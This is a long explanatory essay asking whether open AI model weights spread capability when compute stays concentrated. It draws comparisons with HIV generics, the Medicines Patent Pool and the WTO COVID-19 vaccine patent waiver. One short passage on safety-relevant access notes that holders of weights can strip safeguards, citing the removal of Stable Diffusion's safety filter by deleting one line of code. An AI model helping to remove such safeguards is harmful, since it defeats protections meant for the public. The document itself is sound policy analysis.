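# Do open model weights spread AI capability when compute and deployment stay concentrated?

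## What open weights provide and what running a model requires

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google have all released models this way. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the developer controls, and outsiders can use them only by sending requests. Supporters of open release expect it to spread the benefits of AI and reduce a few companies' control over it. Running a downloaded model still takes chips, electricity, skilled staff and money, all of which are unevenly distributed. Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades. When governments and companies have waived, licensed or pledged drug and vaccine patents, wider production has followed in some cases but not in others.

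### Weights, training and inference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the input into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Running a finished model this way is called inference. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that anyone who has the weights, the architecture (the layout of the layers) and some inference code can use the model. The code is the easiest of these to obtain, since a developer can write it or have a chatbot write it.

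Training sets the values of the weights. The training program runs the model forward over text and compares its predictions with the tokens that follow. It then works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), so each token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic in training as in inference.

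Training and inference costs differ more in timing than in size per token. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats training as a large capital expense incurred once per model generation, and inference as an operating expense that lasts as long as anyone uses the model. In 2023, Seger and colleagues estimated that the compute to train a new general-purpose model cost $10–100 million. People who download open weights avoid that expense but still have to pay to run the model.

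### Open weights, paid access and open source

Most people use AI through a host, a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access, usually by the token. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this managed hosting from local hosting, on the user's own hardware, and from self-hosting, on either the user's own hardware or machines rented from a cloud company. The developer of a closed model decides who may host it, while anyone may host an open-weight model within the terms of its licence.

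The user of a hosted model gets only what the host chooses to return, and the host can change the model without notice, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a fairly strict definition of "open-weight", under which the developer must supply the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's whole probability distribution for any input.

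Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classifies Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight families, and smaller research projects such as Pythia and OLMo as open source. Someone with open weights can use and alter the model, but usually cannot find out how the developer made it.

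### What running a model takes

The first requirement for running a model is enough memory to hold all its weights. Solaiman and colleagues calculated this for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. The model takes up 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight and 810 gigabytes at its original two bytes. An Nvidia H100, a data-center accelerator that then cost about $25,000, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller version needs at least eight H100s, and the larger one needs eleven, or twelve to handle the longest inputs the model accepts. The H100s would cost $200,000–300,000, not including servers and power. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is about seven times as large.

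Running a model also requires arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts two operations per weight for each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights on any one token. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion weights, according to *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), so it needs as much arithmetic as a mid-sized model but as much memory as a very large one.

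Memory and arithmetic together explain why a host can usually run a model more cheaply than a lone user with the same chip. Erdil's simplest model covers one chip, short inputs and a model that uses all its weights. The time for one step, in which each waiting request gets one token, is

time per step = max( *p* × *N* / *B* , 2 × *N* × *b* / *C* )

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* is the bytes per weight, *B* is the bytes the chip can read from memory each second, *C* is the operations it can do each second, and *b* is the batch size, the number of requests the chip serves at once. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, which does not depend on *b*. Dividing the whole expression by *b* gives the chip time per token.

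A chip close to an H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes and does about 1,000 trillion operations a second. For a model of 8 billion weights at two bytes each, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. A lone user therefore pays for a chip that spends nearly all its time waiting on memory, and at Erdil's assumed rent of $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $2.65. A host with 300 simultaneous requests gets 300 tokens from the same read, which brings the cost below one cent per million. Real services fall well short of this ideal, partly because they give up efficiency for speed. Fireworks, a commercial host, sold tokens from a model of this size for about 20 cents per million in 2024. Still, a cheap service needs a steady crowd of users, which downloading the weights does not provide.

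Running a model also takes people. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a study of AI in software security, observes that open weights replace the host's fee with the costs of compute, engineering, maintenance and evaluation. A cheap model that produces many false leads can cost more overall than an expensive one, because someone has to check them. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) notes two advantages for a university that runs models on its own hardware: it can use the hardware for other computing, and it doesn't have to send its data to a company.

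Permission also matters, though less than for drugs. According to Lambert, DeepSeek's licence allows almost any use, while the licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from businesses that sell inference and have more than $20 million in revenue. Courts have tested few of these terms. Governments can also withhold permission to buy the chips, as the United States has done to Chinese laboratories since 2022.

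### What a vaccine maker needs besides a patent

A patent lets its owner stop others from making an invention. A government can override it with a compulsory licence, which permits production without the owner's consent. This may be enough for ordinary pills. *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets* (Gurgula and Hull, 2021) explains that other firms can often work out how to make a small-molecule drug by analysing the drug itself.

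*International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* identifies undisclosed knowledge as the barrier to generic vaccines, whereas the barrier to generic pills is patents. Gurgula and Hull make the same point about mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech sold against COVID-19. They divide manufacturing into six steps: making a DNA template, copying it into mRNA, producing special fats, combining the fats and mRNA into tiny particles, filling vials, and distributing them. The hardest step is combining the fats and mRNA, which takes a custom-built device and exact control of mixing, flow and temperature. Engineers learned how to do this through long trial and error, and owners keep much of that knowledge as trade secrets. A compulsory patent licence does not oblige them to reveal anything beyond the patent itself.

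Knowing how to make a vaccine is also of little use without a plant to make it in. *The complexity and cost of vaccine manufacturing* (Plotkin, Robinson et al., 2017) puts the cost of a facility at $50–700 million and cites a Pfizer site in the United States that took five years and $600 million. Regulators approve the process as well as the product, so a new plant can require new clinical trials. The remedy is technology transfer, in which the original maker provides data, methods and training along with legal permission. Some of the knowledge is unwritten, and *Contrasting academic approaches to COVID-19 vaccine production and distribution* stresses that the two sides usually have to work together directly to pass it on. Pfizer needed 50 experts from 20 fields to refit one of its own plants, according to *From lab to mass production*. *Applying lessons from the Ebola vaccine experience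 for SARS-CoV-2* estimates that transferring a process and setting up a plant for a new vaccine typically takes three to four years.

Unlike a patent, which describes a product that somebody must still manufacture, weights are the finished product. Two factories working from the same patent may make different things, but every copy of the weights is exact and costs almost nothing, and someone with a suitable machine can run the model the same day. But a model uses machine time for every token it produces, whereas a vaccine dose, once made, needs only delivery and a needle. Open weights also don't include the recipe for training the model, and the two can be released separately. With its first LLaMA model, in 2023, Meta published code but gave the weights only to approved researchers. Until the weights leaked a week later, outsiders had something like a patent without a factory, since hardly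 any of them could afford the training run.

### The scarcest input

Economists use the word complements for things that are useful only together. The complements of a set of weights are compute, know-how, permission and money, and Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call weights without them "inert". When complements cannot stand in for one another, output depends on whichever is scarcest:

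output = min( weights, machines, staff, money )

with each input measured by the amount of work it could support. Freeing one input raises output only for those who already have the others.

Three invented organisations show the effect. A company has 100 desktop Macs, enough staff to run 200 and a budget of $2,400 a day. A hospital has one Mac, enough staff to run five and $24 a day. A rural clinic has $10 a day and no machines or technical staff. *AgentFloor* (2026) ran an open model with 26 billion weights on short tool-use tasks, and its figures for a desktop Mac, $0.50 an hour and $0.0022 per completed task, imply about 230 completed tasks an hour. The table uses these figures to show how many tasks a day each organisation's machines, staff and budget would each support once the weights are free to download.

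| | Weights | Machines | Staff | Money | Output per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | no limit | 552,000 | 1,104,000 | 1,104,000 | 552,000 |
| Hospital | no limit | 5,520 | 27,600 | 11,040 | 5,520 |
| Clinic | no limit | 0 | 0 | 4,600 | 0 |

Before the release, nobody had the weights, so there was no output. The release raised the hospital's output to 5,520 tasks a day, which may be all it needs, but the company produced 99% of the total. A second machine would double the hospital's output, and after that money would be the limit. A free machine would not help the clinic, because nobody there could run it.

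The rule is too strict in one respect, because inputs can partly replace each other. Users can store weights at lower precision, rent machines by the hour, or pick a smaller model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that organisations without specialised chips can partly overcome the hardware barrier by running small open models on ordinary servers. It also cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 system, fell more than 280-fold in two years. Small models can also be good enough, as in *AgentFloor*, where the 26-billion-weight model matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on overall success across 30 tasks. How much a lack of compute limits users therefore depends on what they want. A fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper, but the largest open models have been growing, so the best one available is getting more expensive to run.

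### Capability, power and safety-relevant access

Suppose the company offers to run the model for the clinic at one cent a task. The clinic's $10 now buys 1,000 tasks a day, up from none. This increases the clinic's capability, meaning what it can do and how much of it. The company, however, gains power, meaning that it sets the terms, earns the revenue and can withdraw the service. The hospital runs far fewer tasks than the company, but nobody can cut off its copy of the model.

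Arguments about openness often fail to separate these outcomes. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) describe AI openness as a question of who controls the technology, who benefits, and who answers for its failures. Seger and colleagues divide the "democratisation" of AI into development, use, profits and governance, and conclude that open release helps development most and governance least. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, analyses how leading firms can give models away and still shape the businesses that build on them, but also expects some knowledge to spill over to rivals.

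Safety-relevant access, meaning who can study a model, defend with it or misuse it, is a separate outcome from the spread of capability. Seger and colleagues note that paid access is often enough for testing a model's behaviour, but research into its inner workings requires the weights. Having the weights also lets users remove safeguards. The safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion could be removed by deleting one line of code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasises that developers cannot take back a release. Compute also limits safety-relevant access, and outside researchers sometimes lack the machines to run the largest models. But volume matters less here than it does for capability, because an attacker may need only one successful task, whereas a hospital needs thousands completed each day.

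## HIV medicines: patents opened and factories ready

HIV treatment is the clearest case of copies of patented products reaching millions of people who could not have afforded the originals. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying but do not clear it from the body, so patients take them for life. Doctors in rich countries began combining three of these drugs in 1996. According to *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa*, UN agencies, academics and major donors thought this triple therapy was far too expensive for poor countries and argued for spending on prevention instead.

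### The fall in price

Around 2000, a year of triple therapy from the patent owners cost $10,000–15,000 per patient. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* reports that in 2001 Cipla, an Indian maker of generics (copies of other companies' drugs), offered it for $350. Five of the companies that had developed the drugs had already announced discounts for developing countries in May 2000, but *Driving a decade of change* reports that generic makers still charged far less.

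Prices fell unevenly at first. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* compares what several countries paid for the same three drugs in May 2001 and a year later. Haiti's price fell from $12,569 to $1,484, while El Salvador's fell only from $6,251 to $5,583. The average price of a year's treatment in developing countries fell from $464 in 2003 to $137 in 2015, according to *Affordability of adult HIV/AIDS treatment in developing countries*. The standard three-in-one pill now costs less than $45 a year where generics are on sale.

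In the early 2000s, the World Health Organization (WHO) thought 6 million people in developing countries would benefit immediately from antiretrovirals, but about 300,000 were taking them. More than 30 million people worldwide take them today.

### Why copying worked

Antiretroviral pills contain small molecules, which chemists can copy by analysing the drug. The copy's manufacturer gives both versions to a few dozen healthy volunteers, measures the drug in their blood over several hours or days, and compares the total exposure and peak level, instead of repeating the large trials that showed the drug works. Regulators usually accept the copy if the 90% confidence interval for each copy-to-original ratio lies between 80% and 125%. No equally simple test exists for vaccines, whose properties depend on how they are made.

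India also had an industry ready to copy the drugs. It granted no patents on drug products until 2005, when World Trade Organization (WTO) rules required it to, so its companies could make antiretrovirals at home without anyone's consent. They competed on price and combined two or more drugs in a single pill, which is hard to arrange when different companies own the patents on the ingredients. In 2008, 96 of the 100 countries covered by *A lifeline to treatment* bought from Indian generic makers, and only 29 bought from generic makers elsewhere. Production stayed concentrated as treatment spread. Indian firms supplied more than 94% of generic treatments between 2003 and 2015, and *Affordability* names eight companies that controlled the market.

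Countries where the drugs were under patent still needed permission to import or make copies. Some governments issued compulsory licences, as Brazil did in 2007 for efavirenz, saving about $30 million a year. But the threat of a licence worked only if somebody else could supply the drug. *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil* finds that Brazil negotiated well over drugs with emerging generic competitors and less well over atazanavir, which had no WHO-approved generic. In May 2006 Cipla began selling generic tenofovir for $700 a year. At about the same time Gilead, the originator, halved its price in Brazil and announced that it would license the drug to other makers.

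The estimated effects of compulsory licences are modest. Martin-Bassols, Serra-Burriel and Vokinger, in *The Effects of Compulsory Licensing*, studied 21 HIV drugs in 11 countries from 2002 to 2022. After a licence, retail and hospital sales rose by about 0.21 standard deviations and prices fell by about 0.19. Their data exclude drugs that governments imported or charities supplied, which may be where a licence matters most. Countries could also get low prices without a compulsory licence. *Compulsory licensing often did not produce lower prices for antiretrovirals* (2015) found that prices under these licences were often no lower than those paid by the Global Fund, UNICEF and other international buyers.

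But low prices alone did not get people treated. Within a few years of Cipla's offer, Indian makers were quoting $140 a year. Most people who needed treatment could not pay even that, and their governments had little to spend. New international donors, chiefly the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the US programme PEPFAR, then began buying the drugs on a large scale.

*Affordability* records purchases of adult antiretrovirals worth $63 million in 2003 and $1.53 billion in 2015. Dividing by the average prices gives roughly 136,000 years of treatment in 2003 and 11.2 million in 2015. The 2003 budget would have bought about 460,000 years of treatment at 2015 prices, and the 2015 budget would have bought about 3.3 million at 2003 prices. Most of the growth therefore required both cheaper drugs and a bigger budget, although fuller reporting probably explains some of it.

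### How the Medicines Patent Pool works

Once India began granting drug patents, its companies needed the patent owner's consent, or a compulsory licence, to copy new drugs patented there. The Medicines Patent Pool was founded in 2010, with money from the health agency Unitaid, to obtain that consent. Governments used compulsory licences often between 2003 and 2008 and relied on them less after the pool appeared (Boston University, 2025).

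*Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020) describes how the Medicines Patent Pool operates. The pool lists priority drugs with the WHO and other experts, then negotiates with each patent owner for a licence. If the owner agrees, the pool invites generic makers to apply for sub-licences, which require them to meet quality standards and seek regulatory approval. Several companies can hold a licence for the same drug, and one licence can cover up to 131 countries. More than 60% of the licences carry no royalty. On about 30%, the patent owner receives a royalty, typically 5% of net sales. On the rest, the pool collects the royalty and passes it to HIV organisations in the country that paid it.

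Participation is voluntary, so patent owners have a large say in which countries benefit. They often refuse to include upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil and China, which they regard as commercial markets, and the pool itself gives these countries less priority. Coverage drops sharply at the World Bank's income threshold. Among countries within $500 of the threshold when a drug joined the pool, the licence covered 56% of drug-country pairs below it and 18% above it, although the two groups were similar in population, HIV prevalence and health spending. The licences for the standard HIV pill left out Colombia, which faced a price of several thousand dollars per person per year and eventually issued a compulsory licence.

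### What the pool changed

Galasso and Schankerman followed 173 drug products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. They compared the change in licensing after a drug entered the pool for a given country with the change over the same years for drugs and countries outside it (a difference-in-differences design). Entry raised the chance that at least one generic maker held a licence by 66 percentage points, from a base of 13%.

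The pool may have picked drugs that companies would have licensed anyway. In 2010 it had opened negotiations over every drug on its priority list, and most of them failed. When Galasso and Schankerman used the drugs from those failed negotiations as the comparison group, the effect was still 60 points. A comparison of countries on either side of the income threshold also showed a large increase in licences.

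Sales changed much less. The table shows the probabilities that their estimates imply for a given drug in a given country.

| | Outside the pool | In the pool |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generic maker has a licence | 11% | 84% |
| A licensee launches the drug, if there is a licence | 62% | 12% |
| A licensee launches the drug, overall | 7% | 10% |

Their explanation starts from a firm deciding whether to enter a country. It launches there only if

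*R* − *C* ≥ 0

where *R* is the profit it expects to earn while the patent lasts and *C* is the one-off cost of regulatory approval, distribution and marketing. A firm that negotiates country by country also pays for each negotiation, so it asks for a licence only where it means to sell. The pool offers one standard contract for a hundred or more countries. A firm will sign it for the sake of a few good markets and acquire rights in many others where *C* is greater than *R*. The pool makes permission cheaper but does not change *C*. Download counts for open-weight models are a poor measure of use for much the same reason.

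Delays also held back sales. Dolutegravir, one of the pool's quickest successes, was added in April 2014, and two companies had signed up by July, but no generic shipments reached developing countries before spring 2017. Meanwhile, originators tended to withdraw from countries the pool covered, so for the first few years a drug was slightly less likely to be on sale there at all. But after the fourth year, the quantity sold was about 61% higher than it would otherwise have been.

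Wang (2019), in *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, looked at purchases instead of licences, also with a difference-in-differences design. It relies on drugs entering the pool at different times, for reasons that Wang argues had little to do with demand. *Lucy Xiaolu Wang on the Medicines Patent Pool* (2019), a commentary on an early version, reports the main result, that adding a drug to the pool for a country raised the generic share of purchases there by about seven percentage points. The effect was larger where the drug had a patent. It was also larger outside sub-Saharan Africa, where generics had more room to grow, as Wang explains in *Pharma's expensive gaming of the drug patent system is successfully countered*, an article for The Conversation. Wang estimated the benefit to consumers at $700–1,400 million over the pool's first seven years, against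 operating costs of $33 million. That estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without the pool, and the commentary warns that such counterfactuals are always difficult.

The two studies measure different markets. Galasso and Schankerman had sales data for only 32 countries, mostly middle-income ones outside sub-Saharan Africa, and more than half of their pool entries were under five years old. They also could not separate the effect of royalties from that of the licensing company, because every licence with a 5% royalty came from Gilead. Indian factories were running throughout the period, so both studies estimate the effect of adding licences to a working manufacturing system, and neither can show what licences would achieve without manufacturers.

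### Lenacapavir

Gilead's lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, is almost 100% effective at preventing HIV infection. Cullinan (2026) reports in *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* that Gilead licensed the drug directly to six generic makers in October 2024, without royalties. The licenses allow them to sell it in 120 low- and middle-income countries, so Gilead still decides where the generic version can be sold. The announced price of the generic is $40 a year.

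The first generic, from the Indian company Dr. Reddy's, won tentative approval from the US Food and Drug Administration 16 months after the original. Generics of older drugs often took a decade. A long-acting injection is harder to make than a pill, and besides the licence, Dr. Reddy's received money, technical help and regulatory support from Unitaid, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and the South African research institute Wits RHI.

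Supply was still small in late 2026. Generic doses had reached Zambia by 25 November and were due in Uganda within days and in Zimbabwe in early 2027, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). Hetero, another licensee, plans to send 300,000 vials to the three countries, according to Business Standard's *Hetero begins shipments of generic HIV prevention drug to 3 African nations* (2026). By November about 189,000 people in ten countries had received a first dose of lenacapavir, and the Global Fund plans to deliver four times more in 2027 than in 2026. Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) describes demand as far greater than Gilead could supply.

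The supply of a cheaper component, the starter tablets, may now limit the programme. People starting lenacapavir take four tablets over the first two days, along with their first injections, so that the drug reaches a protective level quickly. Each person needs the tablets mainly at the start, so manufacturers can expect few sales. For *Lenacapavir* (2026), the campaign group Make Medicines Affordable asked the licensed companies about their plans. One did not intend to make the tablets and assumed that others would, and another was months away from applying for approval. Gilead replied that the licensees were now responsible for supplying generic versions. The group concluded that "a licence is not an access strategy". If the tablets run short, clinics could keep injecting people who have already started but could not enrol new ones.

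## The WTO waiver of COVID-19 vaccine patents

Patent owners largely set the terms on which generic makers could copy the newer HIV drugs. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend the rules that give patent owners this control for COVID-19 products. WTO members agreed on a much smaller change in June 2022, and three years later no country had reported using it.

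The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), in force since 1995, requires WTO members to offer patents of at least 20 years on inventions, including drugs and vaccines, and to protect copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets. The poorest members are largely exempt until the 2030s. Article 31 allows compulsory licences, provided the patent owner receives adequate payment. The would-be producer must first ask for the owner's consent, except in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. Article 31(f) also requires licensees to sell mainly in their domestic market. A country without drug factories therefore gained little from the right to issue licences, because it had nobody at home to license and foreign licensees could export only the smaller part of their output.

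### Exporting under a compulsory licence

WTO members created an exception for such countries in August 2003 and later wrote it into TRIPS as Article 31bis. *Waiver of the WTO's Intellectual Property Rules*, a briefing by the US campaign group Public Citizen, describes the procedure. The importing country notifies the WTO of the drug and the quantity it needs, and shows that it cannot make enough itself. A foreign manufacturer then gets a compulsory licence from its own government to make that quantity, and must give the product special packaging and labels.

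The procedure's one well-known use involved Apo-TriAvir, a tablet in which the Canadian generic maker Apotex combined three antiretrovirals. GlaxoSmithKline, Shire and Boehringer Ingelheim held the patents, according to The Pharma Letter's *TRIPs mechanism set to fail as Apotex ships ARV*. Canada's health regulator approved the tablet in August 2006, but no country asked for it until July 2007, when Rwanda notified the WTO that it wanted 260,000 packs. That September, Apotex announced that Canada's patent commissioner had issued a licence for 15.6 million tablets. Rwanda formally chose Apotex as its supplier in May 2008, according to the Canadian HIV/AIDS Legal Network's *Canada's Access to Medicines Regime* (2008). The first seven million tablets were due to leave Toronto on 24 September 2008. The second and last shipment was on 18 September 2009, according to Intellectual Property Watch's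 *Last Cheaper AIDS Medicines for Rwanda Under WTO* (2009).

At two tablets a day, the full order was enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. The first shipment alone was enough for about 9,600.

Issuing the licence took about two of the 14 months between Rwanda's notification and the first shipment. Nearly eight more passed before Rwanda chose a supplier, and another four or five before the tablets were ready to ship. Apotex's *Canadian Made Life Saving HIV/AIDS Drug Heading to Africa* (2008) nevertheless blames the law, which made companies repeat the process for every request. Apotex was selling the tablets without profit, so it had little reason to repeat it. *A one-time-only combination* identifies an earlier obstacle, which is that a country has to announce its plans and may then face pressure from drug companies. Rwanda was already importing other generic HIV drugs, as Cronin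 reported for Intellectual Property Watch, so it did not depend on this route.

During the pandemic, Biolyse, another Canadian company, tried to use the same law to make 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine for Bolivia. Johnson & Johnson refused a voluntary licence. Biolyse then needed the vaccine added to a list of products approved for export, but Public Citizen reports that the government did not publish the list, had no clear process for adding to it, and did not make key application forms available. Biolyse never got its licence. In February 2026, South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* described the export system as "practically unused".

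### The proposal and the decision

India and South Africa's *Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* (2020) would have let governments stop enforcing most intellectual property rights on anything used against COVID-19, so they would not have needed a licence for each product. More than 100 countries came to support it. The United States backed a waiver in May 2021, but only for vaccines. The European Union opposed a waiver and proposed in June 2021 that countries rely on compulsory licences instead. The WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022), adopted on 17 June, used compulsory licences as the European Union had proposed, but covered only vaccines, as the United States had wanted.

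| | Proposal of October 2020 | Decision of June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Anything for preventing, containing or treating COVID-19 | COVID-19 vaccines, including their ingredients and manufacturing processes |
| Rights | Patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information | Patents |
| Eligible countries | All WTO members | Developing-country members |
| What it permits | Not granting or enforcing the rights | Compulsory licences, with no limit on exports to other eligible countries |
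| Payment to patent owners | None required | Required, but may be lower for humanitarian supply |
| Duration | A number of years left blank, with the aim of lasting until most people were immune | Five years, with a possible extension |

Most of what the decision permits was already legal. For example, countries could already skip negotiations with the patent owner in an emergency, and the decision confirms this. Correa and Syam, of the South Centre, find that it waives only Article 31(f), the limit on exports. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which campaigns for access to medicines, calls it "a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver" in *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022).

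The export permission was also of little use to the countries best able to export. The decision encourages developing countries that can already make COVID-19 vaccines to promise not to use it, and China had done so in May 2022. Sunder and Sun's *Intellectual Property and "The Lost Year" of COVID-19 Deaths* treats India as excluded too. The decision does not exclude India, because every developing-country member is eligible and the promise is voluntary. But the paper is right that few other eligible countries could have produced vaccines quickly for export.

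Ministers gave themselves six months to decide whether to extend the waiver to tests and treatments. Shortly before the deadline, the United States asked for more time and commissioned a study from its International Trade Commission. The commission reported in October 2023 that high-income countries accounted for about 80% of government purchases of COVID-19 tests and treatments, and lower-middle-income countries for about 5%. Governments of low-income countries had bought none, although international agencies supplied some. The commission attributed the gap to causes including prices, access to intellectual property, regulatory approval and weak health systems. In February 2024 the TRIPS Council, the WTO body that oversees the agreement, reported that members could not agree, and ministers dropped the matter.

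The waiver left out the products for which permission to copy was most likely to help. Some COVID-19 treatments are small-molecule drugs, like the HIV pills that Indian companies had copied. By mid-2023, 56 manufacturers in India were reportedly making COVID-19 treatments. Drug companies voluntarily licensed several treatments but excluded many upper-middle-income countries, as they had with HIV drugs.

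Any country that uses the decision must notify the TRIPS Council. In June 2025 the council's chair said it had received no notifications, according to the Japan Patent Office's *国際的な枠組みにおける知的財産を巡る状況に関する調査*, a survey of international negotiations on intellectual property. That is the latest official statement, and no use had come to light by late 2026. The decision expires in June 2027 unless members extend it.

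### What was scarce at each stage

When India and South Africa made their proposal, no approved COVID-19 vaccine existed. Vaccinations began in December 2020, and production became the main limit. By early May 2021, the United States and the United Kingdom had vaccinated roughly half their people, India 9.4%, and Africa less than 1%.

*Intellectual Property and Technology Transfer for COVID-19 Vaccines* (Abbott, 2023) gives the fullest account of the production problems. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that administers intellectual property treaties, commissioned this study of ten vaccine developers. Johnson & Johnson's main manufacturing contractor failed, AstraZeneca had trouble starting production, and Novavax could not get enough components. CureVac's first vaccine did not work well enough to sell. India's export restrictions further reduced the supply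 to other countries. Abbott thinks the rollout might well have been more equal if Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca had avoided their delays.

By the end of 2021, manufacturers had produced about 10 billion doses, close to the roughly 11 billion that Duke University estimated were needed to vaccinate 70% of the world. Yet only about 4% of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated. Governments that had paid manufacturers in advance received doses first, and some of their contracts restricted resale or export. COVAX, the international programme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by then but delivered less than half. More than 100 million donated doses arrived too close to their expiry date to use.

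By the last quarter of 2022 the world had more vaccine than it could use. Weak health services and widespread distrust of vaccines still made it difficult to get doses to people in some places, but a licence to manufacture more would not have helped with either problem. A company that began work under the June 2022 decision would have had to develop a process, run trials and get approval, and would then have entered a shrinking market. Medicines Law & Policy's *WTO Covid-19 TRIPS Decision* adds that five years is a fairly short time to set up vaccine plants.

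The delay mattered because the deaths came early. Sunder and Sun cite a modelling study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, which estimated that vaccinating 20% of people in low-income countries by the end of 2021 would have prevented 45% of COVID-19 deaths in those countries. To help prevent those deaths, permission had to come by early 2021 at the latest, and only factories that were nearly ready could have used it.

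### Were patents the obstacle?

Supporters of the waiver argued that factories capable of making the vaccines existed. Public Citizen cites a survey that identified more than 260 companies able to add vaccine capacity, although the count includes firms that could only fill and package vials. Companies in Canada, Israel, Denmark and Bangladesh offered to make COVID-19 vaccines but could not get licences. Supporters argued that the vaccines' owners kept supply scarce by choosing who could produce them, and sold first to the countries that paid most.

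Compulsory licences seemed too slow. An mRNA vaccine has more than 100 components, made in over a dozen countries, and patents may cover many of them. A manufacturer might need separate licences for the ingredients, for the finished vaccine, and for import into each country that bought it. A waiver would have covered all of these at once. It would also have protected governments from WTO complaints if they shared secret manufacturing data they already held as regulators.

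Supporters also expected a waiver to help countries that never used it, because companies would offer better licensing terms if governments could allow production without their permission. Brazil's threats to override patents on HIV drugs had worked best when another company could supply the drug, but few companies could have supplied mRNA vaccines in 2021 without the original developers' help.

Opponents held that companies were already licensing as fast as manufacturing allowed. *Ten Reasons Why a COVID-19 TRIPS IP Waiver Is Unwarranted*, published in April 2021 by the US think tank ITIF, points out that the proposal predated the vaccines and cited only two disputes, over tests and respirator masks, as evidence that patents were blocking supply. A batch of vaccine took 60 to 110 days to make, and only three facilities in the world could enclose mRNA in its fatty coating. Even an experienced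 American plant had contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. ITIF also quotes the head of the Serum Institute of India, who said there were enough manufacturers but they needed time to scale up. His company held a licence from AstraZeneca, so he had an interest in the existing system, but he also knew the practical difficulties well.

ITIF also objected that investors might not pay for the next vaccine if governments could suspend its patents, and that rival states might acquire valuable technology. Supporters of the waiver replied that governments had already carried much of the risk through research grants and advance orders. They also noted that cheap generic HIV drugs had not stopped companies from developing new HIV drugs.

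Abbott's findings support ITIF on patents. He found no evidence that any of the ten developers had threatened to sue another manufacturer for patent infringement during the emergency, or to block imports or exports. He also found no evidence that fear of a lawsuit had kept anyone out, although he accepts that it may have. Deterrence is hard to detect, because a company that never starts a project leaves little record of why. Abbott reports no specific case of a company asking for a patent licence and failing to get one, but Biolyse's request to Johnson & Johnson appears to be one, so his evidence on this point is incomplete.

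His findings on know-how support the other side. Moderna had said in 2020 that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it rejected requests from South Africa for help with the fatty particles that carry the mRNA. Trade secrets are intellectual property too, so ITIF goes too far in denying that intellectual property was ever a barrier. ITIF does not dispute that Moderna kept this knowledge to itself, but defends the decision on the grounds that Moderna had spent a decade and billions of dollars developing the technology and planned to use it in other products.

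It is less clear that a waiver would have made companies share their knowledge. Even the broad 2020 proposal would only have released governments from their duty to protect secrets. To make a company hand them over, a government would also have needed a further law or order, and authority over the company. Most of the companies were based in rich countries that did not want to use that authority. A former director of chemistry at Moderna estimated that a modern factory could begin making an mRNA vaccine in three to four months if it had the blueprint and technical advice, but a waiver guarantees neither. Abbott thinks that large-scale production in South Africa might have been difficult during the emergency even with Moderna's help, because trials, approval and building or refitting plants take time.

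Abbott concludes that intellectual property may have limited the spread of production, but that the evidence does not show it was the primary cause of unequal access. WIPO's role in promoting intellectual property is a reason for some caution about the study, though Abbott does not rule out patents and trade secrets as a contributing cause. Abbott reaches no conclusion on whether waiving them would have sped up vaccination, because too little is known about what materials, plants and trained staff were available at the time.

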